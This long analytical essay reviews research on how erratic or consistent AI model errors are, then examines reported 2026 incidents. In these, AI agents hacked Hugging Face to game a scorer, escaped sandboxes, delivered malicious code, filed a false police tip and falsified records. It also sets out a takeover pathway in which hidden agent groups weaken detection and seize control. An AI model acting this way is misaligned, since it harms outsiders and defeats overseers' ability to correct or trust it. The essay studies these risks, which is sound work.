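### Thirty attempts at each question

The main models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models in several sizes. They answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science problems, and MMLU, which covers general knowledge. They also repaired real software in SWE-bench, where unit tests check the result, and answered safety questions, such as how they would respond to being disconnected.

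The researchers collected at least 30 attempts at each question. They checked this number by running 100 attempts per question and found that 30 are enough for stable totals across a whole test, though not necessarily for a single question. In an extreme example, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected.

Bias is how far answers are from the correct one, so the study needed tasks with known right answers to measure it. When the researchers removed the answer options from the safety questions, they could measure only how much the replies differed from each other. The results therefore mostly describe checkable tasks and offer little direct evidence about how a model fails when it has to judge whom an action might harm.

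### Longer work and larger models

Error-incoherence rose with the length of the work in every setting, whether the researchers measured length in words of reasoning or actions taken. Because harder questions take longer, the researchers also compared attempts above the median length with those below it on the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but much less consistent with each other.

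That comparison removes most of the effect of difficulty, but perhaps not all of it. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a short argument can plausibly support only a few of the answers to a question, while a long one can support more. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, regardless of which model answered them. The study can't rule this out. Long attempts are less repeatable either way, though, so the practical warning is the same for someone who relies on an agent.

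Two remedies partly worked. Giving models a larger allowance for reasoning slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several of o4-mini's answers reduced variance in proportion to the number averaged, as theory predicts. Averaging is little use to an agent that acts in the world, because an action such as deleting an archive can't be averaged with other attempts.

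The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, although Hägele and colleagues call that last trend noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on general knowledge, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not become more erratic with size on the hardest questions.

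Arithmetic may explain part of the trend on hard questions. If a model goes from passing a hard test 10% of the time to passing it 60% of the time, its error-incoherence on that test also rises from 10% to 60%, even though the model has not become less reliable.

The researchers also trained their own small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models got larger, they ended closer to the target, and their bias fell faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to carry out a long series of steps reliably. This experiment is the most direct support for their wider argument, but its models had at most about 5 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), while the largest Qwen3 model in the study had 32 billion.

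### From scattered answers to industrial accidents

In their blog post about the study, Hägele and colleagues imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They argue that future failures are likely to resemble accidents more than deliberate plots, because more capable AI will take on longer tasks, errors on longer tasks are more erratic, and making models larger doesn't reliably fix this.

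If this is right, it should apply strongly to lopsided systems. Planning against people who respond takes many coordinated steps, so a system that keeps wandering off course would be a poor opponent. People would also struggle to predict its mistakes.

The conclusion is easy to overstate because error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, not the amount. Suppose a model's squared bias falls from 10 to 1 and its variance from 10 to 5. Its error-incoherence rises from 50% to 83%, even though both erratic and consistent errors have decreased. Error-incoherence also doesn't measure how much harm the remaining bias could do.

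Hägele and colleagues exclude an important case, in which developers train a model towards a badly chosen goal. The researchers expect the resulting bias to dominate as the model becomes more capable, because the model gets better at pursuing what its training rewarded. They therefore recommend more research on reward hacking. They believe their own tasks had no serious fault of this kind.

### Whether inconsistency shows an absence of goals

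RobertM (2026) made the fullest criticism in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. RobertM objected that the study uses "incoherence" in a technical sense, but the publicity shifted to the word's much broader ordinary meaning. A broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent in the technical sense. In the comments, one of the researchers agreed that the word had caused confusion, and the team changed it to "error-incoherence" and toned down the blog post.

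RobertM also thought that the abstract presented the results on model size selectively, since larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. Larger Gemma 3 models, for example, were more consistent on four of the five groups of questions. The revised blog post calls the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent", which is fair.

A model that gives scattered answers can still have a goal, in at least two ways. First, randomness may serve the goal. If a footballer always shot penalties to the left, goalkeepers would learn to dive to that side, so a good player varies the direction. A commenter on RobertM's essay points out that the measure would count such play as incoherent, even if it worked well. This objection applies mainly to contests, and randomness would rarely help a model answer a science question.

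A model could also hide its goal during tests. RobertM complained that the study assumes away schemers, models that behave well while people are watching and pursue other aims later. A co-author replied that a schemer's errors would be consistent and so show up as bias. That is true once the schemer acts on its goal, but the study could measure only what models did in tests, where a successful schemer would show very little bias.

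Another commenter gave the best defence of the inference. A model that was very good at achieving things but had the wrong goal would usually know the best action for that goal and take it every time, so its failures should be consistent. Scattered failures are therefore some evidence against this combination. The commenter considered this evidence extremely weak, and it is even weaker for models that can recognise a test.

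*Utility Engineering* (2025) points the opposite way. It examined which of two outcomes models prefer, and found that larger models were much less likely to have circular preferences, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. In the largest models, the probability of such a circle was below 1%. But these are preferences that models state when asked, and Mythos 5 has shown how far a model's answers can differ from its actions. A model with stable preferences can also make scattered mistakes in pursuing them.

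"Incoherence" may also cover several problems at once. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that at least three kinds of failure contribute to it, each with its own causes and remedies. For example, a model that loses track of its instructions needs a different fix from one that switches between two readings of them, but both failures would raise the variance.

### What models from 2025 can still show

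The researchers did the work in the summer of 2025, and nobody appears to have published a repeat with the leading models of late 2026. Behaviour can change greatly between versions. In the Institute's simulated security challenges, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders in 60% of runs, and Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%. The exact levels of error-incoherence in Sonnet 4 or o3-mini are therefore weak evidence about current models.

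The finding about length may last longer, because it held for every model tested and has a plausible general cause. Small deviations build up over many steps unless something corrects them. Newer models might correct themselves better, and one commenter on RobertM's essay found the study's premise absurd because the whole industry is working to keep agents on course for longer. A co-author of the study replied that companies are trying to reduce total error and aren't really trying to change how it divides into bias and variance. That is a good answer about the past, but it doesn't tell us how error divides now, which thirty new attempts at each question would show.

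### Two tests from July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of copies of capable models doing long, difficult work, conditions in which the study would predict the most scattered failures. Yet over 90% of the agents already established on the shared board joined the attack. If staying out was the right behaviour and about 10% of the agents did so, the pass-or-fail formula gives an error-incoherence of about 10%, and the rest of the error is bias. The agents' aims were also similar, since nearly all the joiners that Wijk and colleagues sampled were trying to learn about the scorer or get access to it.

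This figure probably makes the agents look more consistent than they were, because error-incoherence is meant to compare separate attempts. These agents read the same messages and gave each other work. Perhaps only one agent in 100 would have independently thought of attacking Hugging Face, and the others copied it. Averaging many attempts cancels random mistakes, but it may not cancel one that the agents copied from each other.

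Some of the similarity arose without copying. Wijk and colleagues traced personal mailboxes on the board to two agents that seem to have invented them separately, about five hours apart. Agents had also set up another message board elsewhere about five hours before the main one. These are only two examples, but they suggest that copies of a model with similar problems tend to find similar solutions.

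The replay of Mythos 5's attack on the GitHub maintainer avoids the problem of copying because each trial was separate. Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in only nine of 43 original runs, an error-incoherence of up to 79%. When the researchers restarted it partway through an attack, with all 16 clarifications, it continued in all 25 trials, an error-incoherence of 0. The replay covered just one attack, and the model's notes already contained a plan, but it shows how a model can be erratic about starting something harmful and very consistent about finishing it.

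A co-author acknowledged that the study hadn't examined whether the errors within a single attempt point in the same direction. For an agent, this may matter more than whether separate attempts agree, because a harmful run hurts its victim even if 34 other runs went differently.

The attack on Hugging Face also doesn't fit the contrast between accidents and the pursuit of a goal. The agents pursued a shared aim for days and found new routes when people blocked the old ones, so they were adversaries in practice. But like an accident, the attack rested on a mistake, since the agents already had answers that the scorer would have accepted. Training had sometimes rewarded OpenAI's main model for getting around restrictions, so the case fits Hägele and colleagues' exception for badly chosen training goals better than it fits their main claim.

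The July agents were therefore more adversarial than the claim about lopsided systems implies. They were arguably also more predictable, because agents had already been using message boards and breaking out of their sandboxes for weeks. One incident can't refute a claim about tendencies, but this incident doesn't fit either part of the claim well.

### Why rare erratic failures are hard to find

Sohl-Dickstein thought incoherence would at least be "obvious at every stage of development" and so less likely to surprise anyone. This is reasonable for common failures but not for rare ones, which can still do a lot of damage when millions of people use a model.

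Suppose a model does something seriously harmful at random in one run out of every 100,000. The chance that 10,000 tests all miss it is

(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.905

or about 90%. If people then use the model 10 million times, they can expect about 100 failures.

| Number of tests | Chance that no test shows the failure |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 37% |
| 300,000 | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005% |

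A developer who sees no failures in 10,000 tests can't be sure that the failure rate is as low as one in 100,000. A rate of three in 10,000 would produce no failures in that many tests about 5% of the time, and it would mean 3,000 failures in 10 million uses. These calculations assume that the tests resemble ordinary use and that the model doesn't behave better on inputs that look like tests.

A consistent failure can be as hard to find as an erratic one. If a model always fails on one kind of request, and that request makes up one in 100,000, then 10,000 randomly chosen tests will miss the failure as often as they would miss an equally rare erratic one. Once somebody finds the consistent failure, the developer can reproduce it by repeating the request, then change something and see at once whether the change worked. Repeating a run that failed erratically will almost certainly not reproduce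 the failure. To be 95% confident that a repair had brought the erratic failure's rate below one in 100,000, the developer would need about 300,000 runs without a failure, which would cost $3 million at an assumed $10 per run.

Developers may be able to learn from near misses instead. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the probability that each test request would produce a harmful response, even when the model's actual response was harmless. The highest of these probabilities rose in a regular pattern as they added requests, so they could extend the trend to predict behaviour for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested.

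The method depends on whether the tests include the kinds of request that cause the worst failures. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to real requests marked as toxic, scoring each by the probability that the model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models they tested. If the tests never include some rare kind of request, the near misses on ordinary requests may reveal little about it.

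Schwarzer and Niekum change the model to make the forecast accurate. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret. During training, they repeatedly used a small set of requests to forecast the worst results on a larger set, then adjusted the model to reduce the forecasting error. On new requests, the forecast's squared error fell by a factor of about 60, and the model's worst-case risk also fell.

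These methods work best when a developer can calculate the chance of a bad outcome without waiting for it to happen. This is easy when the outcome is the first word of a response. It is harder when an agent might attack a stranger after a thousand actions, because the chance depends on everything the agent does and encounters before then. The developer may have to estimate it from many complete runs.

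## What the cases share and which catastrophes they point to

Tests can't yet measure how often rare failures happen, so actual cases are still the best guide to how an AI with strong checkable skills but poor judgment could do great harm. The table compares ten of them.

| Case | What was technically strong | Judgment that failed | Who gave direction | What limited the harm | How long it took to stop |
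|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | Spreading between computers | Scope: how fast copies would pile up | One student, before release | The overload exposed it, and it destroyed no files | About two days |
| Stuxnet, found in 2010 | Sabotaging one plant's machinery | Scope: how far copies would travel | A government-backed team, mostly before release | It acted only on specific equipment | Over two years until discovery |
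| Knight Capital, 2012 | Trading quickly | When to stop | Staff, in advance | A shutdown, after which Knight could resell the shares | 45 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Spreading inside company networks | Scope, or concern for outsiders | Russian officers, according to US prosecutors | Little except surviving backups | Almost a month for one hospital group to recover |
| Toxic molecules, 2022 | Proposing molecules that score well | None in the software, though its makers had overlooked misuse | Four researchers | Nobody made the molecules | Under six hours, as planned |
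| Project Vend, 2025 | Nothing exceptional | What the owner wanted, and how to handle tricky customers | Anthropic, through instructions | A small shop with a small budget | About a month, as planned |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Breaking into networks | Telling real findings from false ones, and harm to victims | Hackers, at each main stage | False findings, then account bans | About ten days after detection |
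| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hacking and dividing up work | Scope, harm to outsiders, when to stop or ask | OpenAI set the puzzles, and agents assigned the work | Most runs ended for an unknown reason, and Hugging Face shut out the rest | About four and a half days |
| Malicious code on GitHub, July 2026 | Hacking | Scope and harm to outsiders | UK AISI, which set the exercise | The maintainer refused the code | About three days, ending within an hour of an alert |
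| False police tip, July 2026 | Filling in web pages | Harm to outsiders | Anthropic, through a list of rules | A spam filter | A single act, disclosed 83 days later |

### Patterns and exceptions

Misjudged scope is the most common failure and appears in half the rows, probably because its effects show up late and somewhere else. A programmer sees within seconds whether a program has got into a computer, but may not learn for days which other computers it reached. Stuxnet's makers were right about one part of scope, what the program would damage, but they misjudged or accepted how far copies would spread.

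Very little of the protection came from the systems. A maintainer rejected the malicious code, a spam filter caught the false tip, and the molecules stayed on a computer because nobody wanted to make them. Only Stuxnet's makers built in a limit that held. In most of these cases the harm was small largely because people were alert and the stakes were low, so it is weak evidence that systems with strong skills and poor judgment are safe.

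Outsiders often noticed the problem first. Staff at Berkeley spotted Morris's worm before he tried to send his warning, a Belarusian company reported Stuxnet, and Hugging Face announced a break-in that OpenAI had not yet traced to its own agents. Knight's own staff saw the firm's positions growing but couldn't find the cause.

Some rows don't fit the pattern of great skill with poor judgment. Claudius made mistakes but had no exceptional skill, and submitting the false tip took only a web form. The drug-discovery software did what its users asked, so it misjudged nothing. NotPetya may not fit either, because its makers may not have cared whom it hit.

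The table can't show how often lopsided systems do harm, because nobody investigates an agent that stays within its task. One rate is available from 2026, when Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs after the attack on Hugging Face. It found six in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems, or about one in 23,500. Most of the other runs probably gave the model no internet access, so the rate among runs that could have done harm was higher.

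### A warning scale for loss of control

*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a policy research group, rates the incidents of summer 2026 on a scale from 0, normal operation, to 5, a fundamental compromise of the means of control. It places three incidents at Level 2: the attack on Hugging Face, the break-ins that Anthropic found in its records, and the agents' actions in UK AISI's test. An incident reaches Level 2 when worrying behaviour moves from a test environment to real systems and several pieces of evidence point to the same kind of behaviour. In these incidents, that behaviour was acquiring resources without permission.

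IST finds that in all the incidents, testers had switched off some safety filters, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. The agents also seemed focused on a difficult task and not on any broader goal. The lack of monitoring is the most useful finding because it applies well beyond hacking tests, whereas a hacking filter would probably have done nothing about the false police tip.

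Level 2 describes a kind of behaviour regardless of how much damage it does, so six runs of Claude get the same rating as an attack by 700 agents. IST considered UK AISI's case the most worrying of the three because it combined technical skill with deceiving people, which has long worked well for attackers. But IST published its ratings on 6 August, almost three weeks before the outside inquiry described how far OpenAI's agents had cooperated and tampered with records.

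### Five possible catastrophes

None of the ten cases killed large numbers of people or deprived a country of something essential for a long time. Five kinds of event could do so, and an AI would need very different amounts of judgment to cause them.

Runaway damage to shared infrastructure requires none. A system keeps copying, requesting or changing something until a service that thousands of organisations use breaks down. The Morris worm is the closest case, and OpenAI's agents did the same thing on a small scale when they overloaded their software service on 4 July. *'Warning shots' for AI*, a timeline from the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, includes a case where agents burdened an outside service: OpenAI's agents made roughly 17,000 edits to a German programming wiki in May and June, when they used it as a message board. Overloads tend to limit themselves, since a program that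 disables a network can no longer spread through it. A catastrophe would need damage that outlasts the program, such as corrupted records that banks or hospitals couldn't restore.

An over-broad weapon launched by people requires someone with a harmful purpose, plus enough skill to build the weapon. It becomes a catastrophe if nobody involved judges its scope correctly, or if nobody cares. Of the ten cases, NotPetya comes closest to this catastrophe, and to any catastrophe, since it interrupted banking and power in Ukraine and disrupted surgery in Pennsylvania. AI could let a much smaller group build something similar. If the group wanted to confine the weapon to one country, a lopsided AI might write a limit that passed every test on the group's own computers but failed inside a multinational company's network.

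Defenders will have AI as well. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak (2026), a computer scientist at OpenAI and Harvard, expects it to eventually help them more than attackers. Barak argues that cheap programming would leave companies no reason to put new features ahead of fixing security flaws. A small hospital could also have AI agents watching its network day and night. But attackers may adopt AI sooner, and the organisations with the weakest defences today often can't afford security staff.

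An AI system can fail faster than people can respond only if it is fast and has the authority to act at that speed. The judgment that matters is that of the people who set its limits beforehand. Knight Capital is the closest case, but the firm could resell its unwanted shares at a loss of about 7%. If software controlling a power grid destroyed equipment that takes months to replace, stopping it after 45 minutes would not restore the power. People would have to limit how much the software could break as well as how long it could run. Faster reactions would still help. IST ran exercises in April and June 2025 that simulated a loss of control at an AI company, and found that existing monitoring and response were well behind what AI could do.

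A botched grab for resources or control requires an agent with enough judgment to see that money, computers or passwords would help with its task, but not enough to see that the attempt will fail or hurt people. The July attack on Hugging Face is the closest case. In one of the incidents Anthropic found in its records, a Mythos 5 agent needed an account with an outside service. It tried to get money to pay for the account, failed, and then found a free way to register. Its code ended up running on 15 computers belonging to people who had nothing to do with the test. A failed grab could do enormous harm in a hospital or a bank, because an agent can easily break systems it controls but doesn't understand.

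A lasting takeover would require every part of judgment, especially planning against people who respond to what the AI does. The AI would have to stay hidden or become too strong to remove. It would also have to keep power stations and data centres running, either itself or through people. The July attack is again the closest case, but it was far from a lasting takeover. It lasted days, and the agents showed no sign of aiming to keep control of anything once their puzzles were over.

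An AI that could take over and stay in control would have judgment nearly as good as its other skills. Forecasts of takeover are therefore partly forecasts of when AI's judgment will catch up, and informed people disagree about that. In a November debate that Patel (2026) introduced in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave around a 20% chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%.

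Things could also go badly in ways other than these five. Barak guesses that if advanced AI turns out terribly, the most likely reason will be "death by 1,000 cuts", in which many smaller problems add up and nobody can name a single cause.

### Why poor judgment might make AI safer

An AI system that plans badly tends to get noticed. OpenAI's agents made mistakes, most of which a patient attacker would have avoided: they crashed the service they depended on, left tens of thousands of messages that investigators could later read, and set off an alarm when some of them attacked OpenAI's own systems.

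Early discovery gives people time to change course. According to 80,000 Hours, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter a week after OpenAI's first disclosure, asking the US government to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development. By late August OpenAI had put its largest planned training run on hold. Alexander (2026), in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, observes that most people don't accept that an obvious problem is coming until it arrives. A real superintelligence would understand this and try to avoid giving people a convincing warning, but a lopsided system may give several by accident.

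Long deceptions are also hard for a system that makes frequent mistakes. If a hidden group of agents has a chance *e* of giving itself away each day, then

chance of staying hidden for *t* days = (1 − e)ᵗ

If *e* is 5%, a figure invented for illustration, the group has about a 0.6% chance of lasting 100 days. If *e* falls to 0.5%, the chance rises to about 61%. A tenfold improvement in carefulness would make the deception likely to succeed, so this protection could disappear quickly as models improve.

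Barak gives another reason for optimism, which he calls "bounded misalignment". When current models fail, they usually fail in ways related to the task. A model may cheat at its assignment, but it rarely pretends to do the assignment while pursuing something else. If this holds, a model told to solve puzzles and a model told to catch cheating will not collude, so developers can use AI to monitor AI.

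The July attack partly supports this view, which Barak set out before the incident was public. The agents' misbehaviour stayed close to their puzzles, but agents with different puzzles cooperated on a large scale, and some joined in even though their own puzzles were solvable. However, they all stood to gain from fooling the same scorer, and a model whose job is to catch cheats would not share that interest.

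### Why it might make AI more dangerous

Warnings help only if somebody acts on them. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw models escaping their sandbox in late May and let the evaluation continue. The edits to the German wiki became public only in September, when independent researchers published evidence of them. People can also misread a warning. Platformer, a technology newsletter, acknowledged that it had wrongly believed since the attack that the agents were after an answer key. A company acting on that belief might have protected its answers but not the scorer.

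An AI that judges risk poorly also tries things that a better planner would avoid. An AI that wanted control and planned well would see that it still depends on people to run power stations and repair computers, and that a failed attempt to take control could lead them to shut it down. It would therefore have good reason to wait. An AI that overrates its chances, or never considers the consequences, may try even when it is very likely to fail.

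Threats may not stop such an agent, because deterrence works only on someone who has something to lose and thinks about losing it. In *Ajeya Cotra*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra describes an agent that believed the scorer would fail it whatever it did. Other agents urged it to risk its run on an experiment that could help only them. It reasoned that its own prospects might already be "near zero" and agreed. Agents that still had a chance of passing were more cautious. The group responded mostly to risks that affected the scorer's verdict, so the threat of a lawsuit against OpenAI would not have deterred them.

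Copies of a model can all make the same mistake. Agents throughout the July group believed in the strict scorer, so adding hundreds more did little to correct the error. Stopping a group doesn't necessarily erase what it learned. *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (Patel, 2026) describes three groups of agents that formed one after another at OpenAI over about three months. The third ran on a different model and had no part in the attack on Hugging Face, but it found passwords and notes that the second had left behind and built on them. Each agent worked for a limited time, and none needed a plan that covered weeks, because their shared records let a project outlast any single agent. This weakens the argument that poor planners can't keep a long project going.

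A lopsided system can also rely on others for the judgment it lacks. The spies who used Claude in 2025 supplied that judgment themselves, spending a few minutes on each stage. Making many attempts can sometimes replace judgment altogether, as with the programs for attacking PHP, most of which were useless, but not when each attempt costs a lot or alerts the victim.

### Many reckless attempts or one careful one

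If *n* independent attempts each succeed with probability *p*, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a careful AI tries once to seize some important system, with a 30% chance of success, while a reckless AI keeps trying, with a 1% chance each time. These probabilities are invented.

| Attempts | What happens between them | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 careful attempt | – | 30% |
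| 36 reckless attempts | Nothing changes | 30% |
| 100 reckless attempts | Nothing changes | 63% |
| 100 reckless attempts | Each failure cuts the next attempt's chance by a tenth | 9.5% |
| 100 reckless attempts by identical copies | All succeed or all fail together | 1% |

If nobody learns from the failures, 36 reckless attempts are as dangerous as the careful one, and 100 are about twice as dangerous. If defenders learn something from each failure, the danger stays below a fixed limit however many attempts there are. In the fourth row, even a million attempts would have less than a 10% chance of a single success. Identical copies have the lowest chance of at least one success, but if one succeeded they all would, which could be far worse than one success.

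The evidence from 2026 falls between these extremes. OpenAI learned little from the 4 July outage, since agents escaped again within two days of the repair. Anthropic seems to have learned more from Mythos 5, whose successors almost never attacked outsiders in UK AISI's simulated challenges, though they may have suspected they were being tested. A company also needs time to learn from one attempt before the next, and it has none when hundreds happen at once. It can reduce this danger by limiting how many agents have the same access at once.

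The table counts failed attempts as harmless, which makes the reckless AI look less dangerous than it is. An attempt to take over a hospital's network could fail and still leave the hospital without its records. The careful AI can fail only once, while the reckless one would fail about 99 times in 100 attempts.

### Ajeya Cotra's claim that July was over halfway to takeover

Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the July attack, gave a personal view on 28 August in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra felt that, compared with the reward hacking known six months earlier, the attack was already "more than 50% of the way" to a complete AI takeover. Cotra added a longer explanation two days later.

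In the typical case of early 2026, a single agent edited a test so that its code would pass, or opened an answer file it wasn't supposed to see. By July more than 1,000 agents were working together on projects to undermine a scorer and hide the evidence. Cotra sees a large jump in the number of agents, how well they cooperated, how ambitious and long-lasting their aims were, and how much they deceived. Another jump of that size could lead agents to try to keep a hidden group running inside an AI company. Cotra thinks leading agents will probably be capable of this within six months.

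To get from there to takeover, the hidden agents would weaken the systems meant to detect them and bring newer, more capable models into the group. Meanwhile the company would keep handing more of its work to AI, until the group controlled both the company and the development of later models. If governments and armed forces had come to depend on those models, the group could then seize power by force.

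The 50% describes how far AI had moved from ordinary cheating towards takeover and is not a probability. The six months apply only to the ability to keep a hidden group running. Cotra's argument also avoids the common objection that no current AI could plan a whole takeover campaign, because at first the agents would only have to protect what earlier agents had built, while people gave them more access for ordinary business reasons.

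### Replies to the claim

One reply is that OpenAI's test was nothing like normal use. Hanania (2026), in *What if We’re Already “Solving” Alignment?*, compares such tests to crash tests on cars without seatbelts, airbags or automatic braking. We would learn little about cars on the road from high casualties among the dummies. OpenAI's later experiment supports this, because its customers' harness and instructions made models far less likely to break into outside systems. But unlike a normal crash test, OpenAI's test affected outsiders. The testers had removed some protections on purpose and wrongly believed that the others would hold.

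Other critics object to how people describe the agents. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who argues that talk of agents wanting things or dying distracts from OpenAI's lax sandboxing and obscures why the agents acted as they did. Marcus and Seth were responding to Patel's article, which calls the groups of agents "civilizations", not to Cotra's estimate. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, takes the incidents seriously but also finds the word "rogue" unhelpful.

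Their objection applies to some of Cotra's language, such as "peer altruism". But most of Cotra's comparison rests on things people can count, including agents, messages, days and falsified records. Seth compares an agent carrying out its code to water finding its way down a slope. The comparison is reasonable but not reassuring, because water flowing downhill can still do damage, as it does in a flood.

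Running commands on 41 of another company's servers without permission is hacking, even if the agents were following a logical path that nobody had properly blocked. Higgins (2026) argues in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that the agents were only following that path, not really hacking or cheating. Higgins is right, though, that AI companies benefit from stories about powerful agents.

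The economist Tyler Cowen found it reassuring that the attack did so little harm. Alexander, writing before Cotra's essay, replied that the first rain from a hurricane is light too. That is a good answer about hacking, because NotPetya has already shown how much damage a worse attack can do, but a weaker one about takeover. Nobody has seen an AI takeover, so nobody knows whether the July attack was an early sign of one.

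A stronger objection to Cotra is that the second half of the journey may be much harder than the first. The progress up to July was mostly in skills that improve quickly with training on checkable outcomes, such as breaking into computers and dividing up technical work. The rest would require agents to deceive attentive people for months and plan against their responses. An agent can attempt a hacking puzzle thousands of times in training, but it can't practise taking over a real company that way. Cotra replies that the July agents barely tried to hide from people and could easily have been stealthier if that had been their aim. They may have been able to, but the July records can't show this because few of them tried.

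The later steps would also have to succeed one after another. If there were five, and each had a 60% chance once the previous one had succeeded, the whole chain would have a chance of

0.6⁵ ≈ 8%

At 90% per step, the result would be 59%. These figures are invented too, but they show how someone could accept Cotra's account of July and still think takeover unlikely. People can also block a step. One requires the company to keep supplying computing power and developing new models, but OpenAI responded to the July attack by locking away the main model and holding back its largest training run. It could do this only because it had found the agents. Cotra worries that the next group will hide better, and that companies may cover up the problem without solving it.

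Whether July was halfway to anything also depends on how AI behaviour changes. Barak expects misalignment to either grow or shrink as each generation of AI helps build the next, because it is unlikely to stay exactly level, and thinks developers can make it shrink but says this remains to be seen. In UK AISI's simulated challenges, attack rates fell in the Claude models after Mythos 5 but rose in successive OpenAI models, although the latest of these usually recognised the simulation.

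Cotra's six-month forecast runs to the end of February 2027. If agents managed to hide inside a company, they might still be undetected then. Researchers could test the forecast sooner by building a replica of a company's systems, telling agents to stay hidden in it for several weeks, and asking a separate team to find them.
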